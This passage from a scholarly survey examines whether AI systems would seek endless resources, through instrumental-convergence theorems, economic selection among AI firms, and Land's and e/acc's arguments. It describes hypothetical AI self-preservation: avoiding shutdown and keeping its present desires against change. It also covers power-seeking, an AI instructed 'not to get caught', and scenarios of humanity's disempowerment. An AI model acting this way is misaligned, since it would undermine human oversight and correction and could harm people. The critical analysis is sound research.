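The theorem guarantees only one extracting action, so the agent might take very little. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy universe in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get a unit of energy, which ruins that bit permanently, or use a unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions contain at least as many 0s as there are bits in the region it doesn't care about, it burns all or all but one of the bits in that region.

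The condition about 0s means that the agent still has work to do. If only three 0s remained elsewhere, the agent would need three units of energy and would have no reason to burn a fourth bit. The toy universe therefore shows an agent stripping a region because its goal is large compared with its means, but it doesn't show that every agent would want resources without limit.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that the much larger supply of energy in space is no reason for a superintelligence to leave us and the energy on Earth alone. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, so anyone who expects the agent to leave it must argue that the energy isn't worth the resources needed to collect it. They also reject the idea that trade would protect us, because the agent would trade with humans only for as long as it gained more from trade than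 from force. That might not be long if it were much more powerful than everyone else combined.

They state their assumptions openly. The agent always finds the best strategy, which they say makes it nearly omniscient, and it stands outside the environment it acts on. The regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. The model treats rival agents as part of the environment and assumes the agent can predict their behaviour. Having more resources never does any harm. Because utility depends only on the final state, delay alone doesn't reduce it, which makes acquiring resources first and acting later look better than it often would be.

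In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model establishes a familiar point, that an agent will sacrifice a region for gains elsewhere if it cares little enough about that region. He thinks the difficult question is how little a real AI would care. He also complains that such theorems include almost nothing about the people who design the agent, and often concern agents without much moral understanding or motivation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could accept some of this. They conclude that people should either avoid building maximisers or give them goals that protect the places where humans live, and they call their theorems trivial for anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

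### What randomly chosen desires favour

One could test the claim about "almost any goal" by picking goals at random and seeing how often they favour acquiring resources. Gallow does roughly this in *Instrumental Divergence* with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. He gives each way the world might turn out a random score for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Every world has the same expected score, a score is as likely to be a given distance above that average as below it, and each world's score is independent of the others. Sia then maximises expected utility.

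In a single decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, Sia is more likely to prefer some than others, and Gallow finds three biases.

Sia tends to prefer options that leave less to chance. The value of a certain outcome is a single random score, while the value of a gamble is an average of several scores, and averages vary less. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the value of an option that leads to each world $W$ with probability $P(W)$ has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\sum P(W)^2}$. This is $\sigma$ for a certain outcome and about $0.71\sigma$ for a fifty-fifty gamble. The certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best or the worst option available.

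Sia also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, and changing its desires would make it choose the first. If it keeps its current desires, it can choose whichever prize it now prefers. It therefore keeps them more than half the time, even when it may also care about whether its desires change.

The remaining bias is towards options that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others. If each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite, it waits nine times in ten.

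Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or greater intelligence in Sia, his hypothetical AI with randomly generated desires. He thinks that becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what its more intelligent self will do. He also distinguishes a preference for further choices from a preference for safety. In his example, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if Sia survives, leads to the same choice again. Sia is likely to choose Russian roulette because it offers more possible decisions.

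He also argues that Bostrom conflates the claim that having resources would be useful with the claim that pursuing them would be rational. Gallow could do a lot with a billion dollars but isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values his time more than a small chance of the money. An AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to hoard anything, since that would delay the milk. People often reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with much less sacrifice. Gallow answers that a sacrifice is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires. That is a fair warning, but it only partly answers Bostrom. The agent's desires determine whether it minds having the galaxy full of probes, but whether a probe returns more energy than it uses is an engineering question.

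An obvious objection to Gallow's model is that none of its decisions includes an option like gathering resources, where the point of acting now is to be able to do more later. He compares complete plans, but the claim about resources concerns how good plans begin. Suppose Sia can paint a wall in one of two colours from the shed, or first go to a shop and choose from eight others. Any one colour from the shop is as likely to beat a given colour from the shed as to lose to it. But if all ten are equally likely to be Sia's favourite, the best plan starts with a trip to the shop eight times out of ten.

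Gallow can explain that result by the bias he identifies towards options that leave more choices later. He grants that this bias may favour acquiring resources in particular decisions, but denies that it generally does. Resources that gave Sia more choices might also make the outcome less predictable, which would count against acquiring them, and his results don't show which effect would be larger.

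The random scores are harder to defend. Because they are independent, even if you know that Sia loves a world with a million paperclips, you can't infer how it would feel about one with a million and one. Random scores would almost never produce a goal for which more is steadily better, like winning chess games or calculating the digits of pi. Yet these are the goals that worry Omohundro and Bostrom, and the ones for which extra resources are most clearly useful. Gallow has shown that rationality alone doesn't produce a general desire for resources, but not that the goals engineers are likely to give a machine wouldn't produce one. He might agree, since he ends by calling for empirical work on what AI systems will want.

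### When more power is better for everyone

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He also imagines an agent with randomly chosen final goals but makes weaker assumptions about them. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, that no pattern of preferences is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He doesn't require the outcomes' scores to be independent.

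Tarsney measures power by the range of "lotteries" an agent can bring about. A lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. For example, someone who can seed clouds might bring about a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of sun. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the agent's range in every direction, so that the agent can do slightly better at anything it might try, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may sometimes work this way, though he warns that this idealises them quite a bit.

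Gallow had anticipated the general approach and thought it proved too little. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is useful, but so is being able to dance the Macarena without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his results also show that an agent would give something up to gain power. Suppose an agent can expect 0.80 units of utility now and 0.85 with more computing power, but trying to get it might leave the agent with nothing. The agent should try if the chance of disaster is below about 6%. This is a more substantial conclusion than the claim that abilities gained without sacrifice are never bad. It also shows that an agent already doing well won't accept much risk.

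In real choices, gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will prefer. For example, in a world with four possible outcomes, one position might let an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each.

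An agent that dislikes only one of the four outcomes should take the first position, which lets it avoid that outcome completely. The second position leaves a one in six chance of it. An agent that likes only one of the four should take the second position, which gives it a one in two chance of getting that outcome instead of one in three. Neither position is more powerful for every goal, so you need to know something about the agent's goals to predict its choice. Instrumental convergence was supposed to allow such predictions without that knowledge.

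The result also has implications for growth. Both kinds of agent might gather resources, but an easily pleased one mainly wants protection against a few bad outcomes and might stop expanding once it is safe enough. A demanding one might continue for longer, and has more reason to take risks to get more.

Tarsney thinks the forecast works better for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with nearly every goal, so an agent would be strongly tempted to seek it unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. In a world like ours, with many powerful actors, seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other things an agent wants, such as a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what an AI would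 do in such a world.

An agent with absolute power in this sense could already bring about any outcome with certainty, so it would gain nothing from more power, however many stars were left to acquire. Real agents might never quite reach that point, but they would gain less from additional power as they got closer.

### Useful, likely and catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that writers often conflate. The weakest is that some things, such as money or power, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue them. The argument that AI would cause a catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

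Thorstad says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Hardly anyone tries to take over the world, and he doubts this is only because they expect to fail, since most people don't find the prospect appealing.

This separates him from Omohundro's robot, which has no second goal to stop it. Those who expect a catastrophe usually reply that AI systems will be misaligned and so won't share our scruples. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but points out that it comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but almost certainly harmless. To disempower humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about our losing control, or care so much about something else that it thought the loss worthwhile.

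Thorstad discusses real cases in which training went wrong. In one, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests, a small example of an agent coming to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake. Thorstad thinks such failures are little evidence about advanced systems, because they come from simple agents and language models understand far more about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understood the objection, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do over a long task when nobody was asking it about ethics.

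Thorstad also examines a 2021 theorem by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues. It shows that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent does better by keeping its options open, so it tends to avoid being shut down. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad finds little argument for this step, and he tests the method behind the theorem by changing the example. In his version, the designers replace the single "off" state with a large "Dreamland" of connected states, in each of which the agent does something harmless like counting sheep. The agent can never leave Dreamland, but Dreamland contains so many options that, by the same reasoning, most agents should choose to go there.

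If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that counting one flock is much like counting another, then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of options. Either way, having more options isn't the same as having more resources, since an agent could have endless choices in Dreamland on a fixed supply of electricity.

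Thorstad adds that we can infer little about a particular agent from how most possible reward assignments turn out. He has many ways to harm an old lady and few ways to help her across the road, but that doesn't make him likely to harm her, because his values came from his upbringing, not a random draw. This is a good reply to anyone who treats an AI's goals as random. How much it reassures us depends on whether training shapes an AI's values as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's, and we can't learn that from a theorem about random goals.

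### Some resources or unlimited resources

These criticisms do little to weaken the claim that capable agents will acquire some resources. An agent with an unfinished goal will usually acquire something useful for it if it can do so without giving up much. Gallow's point about billionaires doesn't contradict this, because he would have to give up more to get the money than it is worth to him. Thorstad pursues his salary for much the same reason the robot pursues chess books.

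Unlimited acquisition is a much stronger claim. It requires that each additional unit of resources always be worth more to the agent than whatever it gives up to get it, including time, safety and anything else it values. Bostrom describes a case where this could hold for an extremely long time. Self-copying probes let the agent expand while giving up almost nothing, it has no rivals, and it has no second goal that expansion would damage. If any of these conditions changes, the agent may stop. The milk carrier stops because it is in a hurry, and the paperclip maker stops after its sixth check because it loses a billionth of a unit with each one.

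Unlimited acquisition is also different from Thorstad's catastrophe. An AI that wanted only the surface of the Earth would stop growing once it had taken it, but that would still be catastrophic for us. An AI that valued the Earth as it is and expanded forever through uninhabited space might do us no harm.

To expand without end, a machine would need a goal that more resources always help it achieve, and nothing else it cared about enough to stop for. It wouldn't need capitalist values, or any human values. Whether many AI systems will be like that depends on how people build and train them, and we can't infer it from instrumental convergence alone.

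## The view that competition produces growth whatever agents value

Even if very few AI systems have goals that call for endless expansion, those few could end up owning most of the economy. Economic selection is the process by which firms or agents that reinvest and expand come to hold most of an economy. It depends on differences in their behavior, whatever their reasons.

### Firms that survive by luck

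The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether the profits came from skill, greed or luck. He suggested studying which firms survive instead of assuming, as textbook economics does, that each firm chooses whatever will bring the most profit. In an uncertain world, he objected, nobody can know which choice that is.

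Alchian imagines thousands of travellers driving out of Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon the only travellers still moving are on that road. An observer might credit them with foresight. If someone then moved the petrol to another road, different travellers would keep going, even though nobody had changed roads. Real firms do better than chance because they copy successful rivals, and some innovate when they copy imperfectly.

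On this account, firms have to beat only their actual rivals, so if no firm in an economy expands, selection has no expanding firms to favour. Selection also depends on profit rather than size, so a bakery that pays its whole profit to the family that owns it can survive every year without adding an oven.

### From surviving to expanding

Firms can expand by paying for new capital out of their own profits. The firms that earn the most have the most to reinvest, so they grow fastest and eventually dominate the market. Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson developed this argument, and *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of this research, describes their work.

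Suppose two groups of AI-run firms start with equal capital, and both earn 10% a year on it. One group reinvests 90% of its earnings and grows by 9% a year. The other reinvests 50% and grows by 5%. After $t$ years, the first group's share of all the capital is

$$\frac{1.09^t}{1.09^t + 1.05^t}$$

After 50 years the first group has multiplied its capital by 74 and the second by 11, so the first holds about 87% of the total. No firm has changed its behaviour, but the economy's growth rate has risen from 7% to about 8.5% because more of the capital belongs to the faster-growing group. After a century the first group holds about 98% of the capital.

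The slower group might not mind its small share, since it is eleven times richer than at the start and for the first 43 years pays its owners more each year than the faster group does. The share becomes a problem if both groups need something whose supply can't grow with them. If the price of land rises in line with the economy's total capital, the slower group's capital will buy only about a quarter as much land after 50 years as it did at the start. Its firms would then face a growth imperative, meaning they would have to grow to avoid serious loss.

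The example assumes that the return stays at 10% however much capital there is. Nelson and Winter similarly assumed fixed prices and the same technology for every firm. When Blume and Easley let prices respond, they found that the process might never settle, and that inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones. Which firm is most profitable depends on prices, and prices depend on who holds the capital.

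### A perfectly obedient AI in an unrestrained market

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that competition would produce growth even if no programmer chose it as a goal, because competition favours the firms that keep the most earnings to reinvest. Most writers on dangerous AI imagine that programmers have given a machine the wrong goals, but Pueyo assumes that they have solved this problem and that superintelligent machines serve the market perfectly. He also assumes that governments do little except support markets and that technology has advanced almost as far as it can. These assumptions let him show where selection among firms would lead without most political and technical limits.

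Pueyo's equation gives the retained earnings of all firms together. In simplified notation, it is

$$RE = F - wL - iK - \delta K - g$$

- $F$ is what firms produce from natural resources, labour $L$ and capital $K$, which includes intelligent machines. It also depends on environmental conditions, such as the climate.
- $wL$ is the wage bill.
- $iK$ is what firms pay households for the use of capital, as dividends and interest.
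- $\delta K$ is depreciation, the loss of value as capital wears out.
- $g$ is taxes, minus whatever firms get back from governments.

To see the pressure on a single firm, suppose it has capital of 200 and produces 100 a year. It pays 50 in wages, 10 to its owners and 15 in tax, and loses 10 to depreciation. It reinvests the remaining 15, so its capital grows by 7.5%. An identical rival that pays its owners nothing can reinvest 25 and grow by 12.5%. If these rates hold, the rival will be about two and a half times the size of the first firm after twenty years.

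Pueyo expects wages to fall, partly because machines compete with workers and partly because firms shape what people want. He cites evidence that advertising leads people to work longer hours for lower wages, and expects AI to make such persuasion much stronger. Wages would fall to the minimum people need to survive and work, or to nothing if human labour stopped being competitive. But he thinks humans might remain cheaper for some jobs, because people are made of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines use minerals that are getting scarcer.

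The owners fare no better. They are useful today because they decide where capital goes, but automated systems already accounted for half to two-thirds of trading in American shares when Pueyo was writing. A firm that paid its owners would probably lose to one with no effective owners, or one owned by other firms. Payments between firms cancel out in the total, so $i$ could fall to zero. Pueyo compares humans living on such profits to parasites on a more capable organism. Parasites offset high death rates by breeding quickly, which humans could hardly do.

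With little or no income, people would buy very little. Firms would sell mainly to other firms that wanted to expand, and Pueyo says this demand "would serve no purpose". He is unsure whether the economy as a whole would grow as fast as possible, since firms pursuing growth might hinder one another. He also rejects Bostrom's suggestion that even a minute share of an astronomically large economy would be a fortune, because such a share might not buy enough food if firms needed the land and energy used to produce it.

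Pueyo's step about owners needs more support. Shareholders can replace managers who refuse to pay them, and courts enforce their rights. An ownerless firm would have to become large before anyone used the law against it. The thought experiment leaves out most such interference by design, so it shows what selection might do if nobody intervened. His prediction about wages depends less on that assumption, because an employer can stop hiring.

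### Patience and prudence

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would divide into thrifty people "enjoying bliss" and improvident people living at subsistence level. Becker proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). In his model, households differ in their discount rates, meaning how much less they value a benefit for each year it is delayed. In the only steady state, the household with the lowest discount rate owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

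*On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) went further and proved that, when time is continuous, the economy always reaches this division of ownership and approaches the steady state. The proof relies on strict assumptions that a fixed number of households live forever and foresee all future prices, that nobody can borrow, and that one household is more patient than every other. In some models that divide time into separate periods, less patient households never permanently lose their capital.

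The steady state has no growth. Each extra unit of capital produces less than the last, so returns fall as capital builds up. Suppose the most patient household has a discount rate of 2% and the next most patient has 5%. Once the return after depreciation has fallen below 5% for good, the second household tends to run down its savings. The first can keep accumulating until the return reaches 2%, and then it stops. Competition has left one household with all the capital, but the total amount of capital is constant. Endless growth would require something else, such as continual technical progress, to keep returns high.

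Investors' attitudes to risk can also affect how fast their wealth grows. Suppose an investment doubles the money put into it in half of all years and loses 60% of it in the other half, for an average gain of 20% a year. An investor who stakes everything each time turns 100 into 80 over one good year and one bad year, losing about 11% a year. An investor who stakes a third of their money each year turns 100 into about 107 over the same period, gaining 3.3% a year. No other fraction does better in the long run. An AI that valued energy in proportion to its amount would stake all its energy on such an investment every time, because that has the highest expected utility, and would almost certainly end up with next to nothing.

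In real markets the odds depend on prices, which depend on what everyone else does. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that the investor whose share of wealth has the highest expected growth rate still does best. If only one investor has the best rule, they eventually hold all the wealth. One winning rule is to save at least as large a fraction as anyone else and divide the savings among assets in proportion to their true probabilities of paying out. This requires knowing those probabilities, and the model assumes a separate asset for every possible outcome.

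Rational investors will fall behind if they prefer to spend more now, and some rational ways of dividing savings between assets lose to irrational ones. Blume and Easley found that when the range of assets is incomplete, irrational optimists can push prices so high that rational investors choose to spend instead of save, and eventually disappear from the market.

AI-run firms may be well suited to this contest because they have no households to support and could save almost everything they earn. But the contest rewards thrift, accurate beliefs and limited risk-taking, which an AI with modest aims might also have. An investor could also win in a shrinking economy, because the contest is over shares of wealth.

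### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the same reasoning to AI systems. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems would meet all three conditions because companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and users copy the systems that work best. Hendrycks adds that millions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime.

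In Hendrycks's example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less scrupulous company tells its own AI not to get caught. The second AI has all the first one's options and more, so it will tend to do better and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks calls the result selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense. The system doesn't have to intend this, just as a lion that kills a rival's cubs doesn't intend to spread its genes.

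Hendrycks contrasts "fitness convergence" with instrumental convergence. A system that pursues power to the extreme may spread less well than a more restrained one, for instance because others unite against it. Selection would then remove some of the single-minded maximisers that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. But he expects successful AIs to use more energy, or to spread copies of their information through more of space and time, so the population could still expand even if individual systems are restrained.

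Both the direction and the intensity of this selection are uncertain, though Hendrycks concludes that only the intensity is. Dogs meet all three conditions, and people have bred many of them to be docile. As long as customers and governments decide which AIs get copied, obedience and honesty could help a system spread. His conclusion depends on people giving up those decisions under competitive pressure, or on AIs taking them over.

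*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might give up their influence over the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. The economy serves people fairly well because it depends on them as workers and customers. If AI did the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose to faster rivals. GDP might rise quickly while most activity went into building computers and running calculations that no human had any use for, and this could happen even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked.

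People might keep a comfortable income while losing influence, or AI firms might outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these gradual scenarios depend on uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms still needed human workers, people would keep some influence over the economy through their wages.

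### Civilisations that spread through space

The economist Robin Hanson applies a similar argument to whole civilisations. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), he and his colleagues call a civilisation loud if it expands fast, lasts a long time and visibly changes the region it occupies. Loud civilisations would be much easier to notice than quiet ones, even if quiet ones were more common.

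If only one civilisation in a thousand expands, but it comes to occupy a million times as much space as each of the others, it will hold about 99.9% of all the occupied space. If AI systems ran these civilisations, an astronomer would see mostly the work of the one that expanded, even if nearly all of them had no wish to expand. Hanson and colleagues use this to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. Expanding civilisations eventually fill the available space, so any species that sees a universe that looks empty must have appeared before that happened.

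*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts much of this model but disputes that expansion has to be visible. Machines could spread without harvesting energy on the scale of a galaxy, so an empty-looking sky doesn't rule them out, and astronomers can't yet tell whether advanced machines usually expand. Hanson's argument is about which civilisations fill the most space, and it gives no reason to think a particular AI would be one of them.

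### Rules and taxes

A rule that binds every firm puts none at a disadvantage, so regulation can stop selection from rewarding harmful behaviour. Hendrycks points to aviation, where American regulators must approve aircraft designs before they enter service and deaths on commercial flights fell by 95% in twenty years. Pueyo is less hopeful about AI, because global markets limit what any one government can do and nobody knows how to write rules for such varied software. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries which gave up some of AI's economic benefits would fall behind those that didn't. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

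Pueyo would rather change what competition rewards. Customers and governments could favour firms that score well on an audited "common good balance sheet", so that good wages and low resource use would help a firm grow. O'Neill and colleagues' plan to teach AI the idea of enough may need something like this, since an AI that learned this idea could otherwise lose business to one that hadn't.

Taxing everyone's earnings at the same rate slows selection but doesn't stop it. If a government took half of both groups' earnings in the reinvestment example, their growth rates would fall to 4.5% and 2.5%, and the faster group would still hold 72% of the capital after 50 years. Taxing only the faster group, at about 44%, would equalise their growth rates and stop selection.

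A progressive tax can do this without singling anyone out. Sarte (1997) showed in *Progressive taxation and income inequality in dynamic competitive equilibrium* that agents with different levels of patience can all keep an income in the long run under such a tax. Suppose capital earns 5% before tax. Each agent builds up wealth until its after-tax return on extra capital falls to its discount rate, and then keeps what it has. A patient agent with a discount rate of 2% reaches that point when its tax rate on extra income is 60%, and a less patient agent with a discount rate of 4% reaches it at 20%.

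Population growth can also keep the most patient agents from acquiring all the capital. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin modeled a growing population and found that less patient agents sometimes hold capital permanently.

Keeping the tax in place is the harder problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government funded by taxes from AI firms no longer depends on its citizens' work. Redistribution would protect people's incomes but make them more dependent on a state with less reason to listen to them.

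### Agreements, monopolies and collapse

AI systems could agree to stop expanding, but a small group that refused could undo the agreement. If firms with 99% of the capital grew by 5% a year and the remaining 1% grew by 9%, the holdouts would own half of everything after about 123 years. The majority would have decades to notice and act, so the agreement could last if its members were willing and able to enforce it.

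Hendrycks similarly proposes an alliance of AIs and humans that would restrain any system trying to dominate. He admits that the alliance would fail if one agent became stronger than all the others combined, and that the AIs might turn it against humans. Pueyo also thinks automated firms could cooperate over shared problems such as scarce resources, but sees no reason for them to leave any of those resources to people.

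A single dominant agent would end the competition. It could stop growing without losing anything to a rival, so whether it continued would depend on its goals. But the race to become dominant might favour agents that expand. The winner would also have to prevent new competition among its own parts. Hendrycks notes that large organisations delegate work to departments that then pursue their own interests. Self-copying probes many light years apart would be harder to supervise than departments, and a faulty copy that reproduced faster would spread.

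Competition can also destroy what growth depends on. Each fishing boat gains by catching more today, even when its crew knows that the fish will run out, because holding back leaves more for the other boats. Selection favours the boats that catch the most until there are no fish left, and then every boat goes out of business.

Groups that limit their fishing can win out when each group has its own lake, because the groups that overfish collapse and the others can take their place. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about human cultures, saying that practices that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. AI firms that shared one planet's climate would be like groups fishing in the same lake, where restraint doesn't protect a group from the others' overfishing. Competition could make these firms expand for a long time, but it wouldn't make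 them stop before they damaged the climate.

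## The views that intelligence itself would embrace growth or reject it

Some writers think intelligence itself would determine an AI's final goals, which can't be inferred from the usefulness of resources or the pressure of competition. The British philosopher Nick Land expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to care only about expanding its own intelligence. Others expect such a machine to examine its goals and give up pointless ones, including endless growth. Both camps reject the view that intelligence only finds the means to a goal and doesn't change the goal itself.

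### Land's case against orthogonality

Land made his argument in a blog post called "Against Orthogonality", which *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes and disputes. He starts from the drives that Omohundro described, such as self-preservation, efficiency and resource acquisition. Omohundro and Bostrom treat these as means to whatever else an agent wants. Land thinks agents have no other real purposes, because nature has never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning the overgrowth of a means into an end. For example, sugar helped our ancestors survive, and now people like cake for its own sake. In his words, "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". He considers intelligence the greatest of these drives because it improves the pursuit of all the others.

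The evolutionary claim may well be true. *Of Machines and Monkeys* grants that love, loyalty and altruism could have begun as adaptations. But if selection turned those means into ends, people now value them for their own sake. A parent who would die for a child has a final goal other than self-preservation or resource acquisition, whatever its origin. Machines' goals can change in the same way, but Thorstad's key-collecting agent ended up pursuing keys, not intelligence.

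In another essay, Land imagines that Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing would be self-defeating, because Gandhi has to trust thinking in order to weigh the question, and the pill offers better thinking. But Gandhi can trust his own reasoning without being willing to risk his values to improve it. He could also look for a slower method that is less likely to disturb them. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) accuses Land of making his position immune to reasons. That seems fair here, because if every objection requires thinking, and all thinking concedes Land's point, no objection could count against him.

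Land also argues that a machine devoted to improving itself would beat one that had to keep serving some outside goal. This is the economic selection argument applied to intelligence instead of capital. Some of his defenders say the self-improving machine would have an advantage because an AI that wanted paperclips would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new concepts as its understanding of the world changed, while a rival that wanted only intelligence could skip that work.

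How much this matters depends on how much the translation slows the AI's growth. If growth fell from 9% a year to 8.99%, the AI would take about 7,600 years to fall to half its rival's size. Until it was time to make paperclips, it would have the same reasons as its rival to become more intelligent. And if it got far enough ahead early on to prevent competition, it could keep its goal indefinitely. Land's argument gives some reason to expect self-improving machines to win a long, open contest, but very little reason to think a machine with another goal has failed to understand something.

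### The physics behind effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) shares Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but bases its case on physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text from 2022, the pseudonymous Jezos argues that life arose through "dissipative adaptation", in which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings. Jezos concludes that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). On this account, organisms, minds, companies and markets are successively better at doing this, and the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding the process up. The movement does not particularly favour biological life. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) similarly answers "an unequivocal no" to the question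 of whether the growth of computing should stop, and calls the scaling of systems a physical imperative.

A century earlier, the biophysicist Alfred Lotka made a related argument in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922). He wrote that organisms have an advantage if they are good at directing available energy into uses that help preserve their species. Bettencourt explains the reasoning in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*. Every organism needs energy from its environment, and those that harvest more can sustain more of their kind, so natural selection tends to increase the flow of energy through living things.

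Bettencourt thinks this must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. But Lotka limited the claim to what is "compatible with the constraints to which the system is subject". A desert cactus, for example, is more likely to run out of water than light, so it keeps its pores closed during the day, even though this limits how much sunlight it can turn into sugar. Lotka's principle also describes which organisms leave descendants, and it can hold even if no organism wants more energy.

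Jezos relies more on the physicist Jeremy England, whose result is stranger because it doesn't require reproduction. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a large collection of particles that exchanges heat with surroundings at a constant temperature while some outside force pushes on it in a changing pattern. They ask which of two arrangements, A or B, the particles are more likely to reach in a given time. In simplified notation, their answer is

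$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \Delta\ln\Omega + \Delta\ln R + \Delta\Psi - \Delta\Phi$$

where each $\Delta$ is the value for A minus the value for B.

- $\Omega$ measures how many microscopic states count as the arrangement. Disordered arrangements have more, so they are easier to hit by chance.
- $R$ is the probability of the process running backwards. Low barriers speed up travel in both directions, so a state that is easy to leave is often easy to reach.
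- $\Psi$ is the average heat released on the way, divided by the temperature.
- $\Phi$ is a correction for how much that heat varies from one path to another.

Effective accelerationists emphasise $\Psi$. Other things being equal, particles are more likely to reach an arrangement if they release a lot of heat on the way, and when an outside force drives the system, much of that heat comes from the work the force does.

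Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle on the middle of three ledges, with equal barriers on both sides. Left alone, it is equally likely to hop left or right. In their example, an outside force makes the left ledge and its barrier rise and fall together very quickly. Most hops to the left happen when the barrier is low. The left ledge is low then too, so the particle drops onto it and releases heat. The force therefore makes hops to the left more likely, even though the particle has no preference for the left ledge or for heat. If the undisturbed barrier is ten times the typical thermal energy, a hop to the left is about 148 times as likely as a hop to the right at the best moment, and about 27 times as likely over a whole cycle.

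The example holds the other terms equal by design. In general, according to Perunov and colleagues, disorder and high barriers can outweigh the effect of heat. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls the link to real physical systems "still somewhat controversial". The underlying equation shows that a path that absorbs work is more likely than the same path in reverse, but the particles might still be more likely to take a completely different path. A driven system can also come to absorb less energy. Marsh describes a simulation by England and two colleagues in which absorbing energy carried a set of chemicals into states that absorbed less than the earlier ones.

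*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics but argues that it predicts very little about life. A tree turns sunlight into chemical energy and eventually into heat, but bare soil in the same place would turn the sunlight into heat directly. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it receives about as much sunlight in total, and it turns it into heat without any life. A civilisation that burned nuclear fuel might produce more heat than a lifeless planet, because it would release energy that might otherwise stay locked up. But the theory also requires an outside force that does work on the system, and as far as we know nothing outside the universe does work on it, so England's result can't show what the universe as a whole favours. England was cautious too. In a 2015 article, quoted in a comment on *The predictive power of dissipative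 adaptation*, he wrote that dissipative adaptation should seem "too simple an idea to be true".

### Why a tendency is not a reason

Even if Jezos were right about the physics, an agent would need a further reason to pursue growth. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) uses Daniel Singer's rule that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Its example of breaking the rule is concluding that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. To argue from thermodynamics that we ought to pursue growth, effective accelerationists need a premise such as "we ought to help along whatever physics makes likely".

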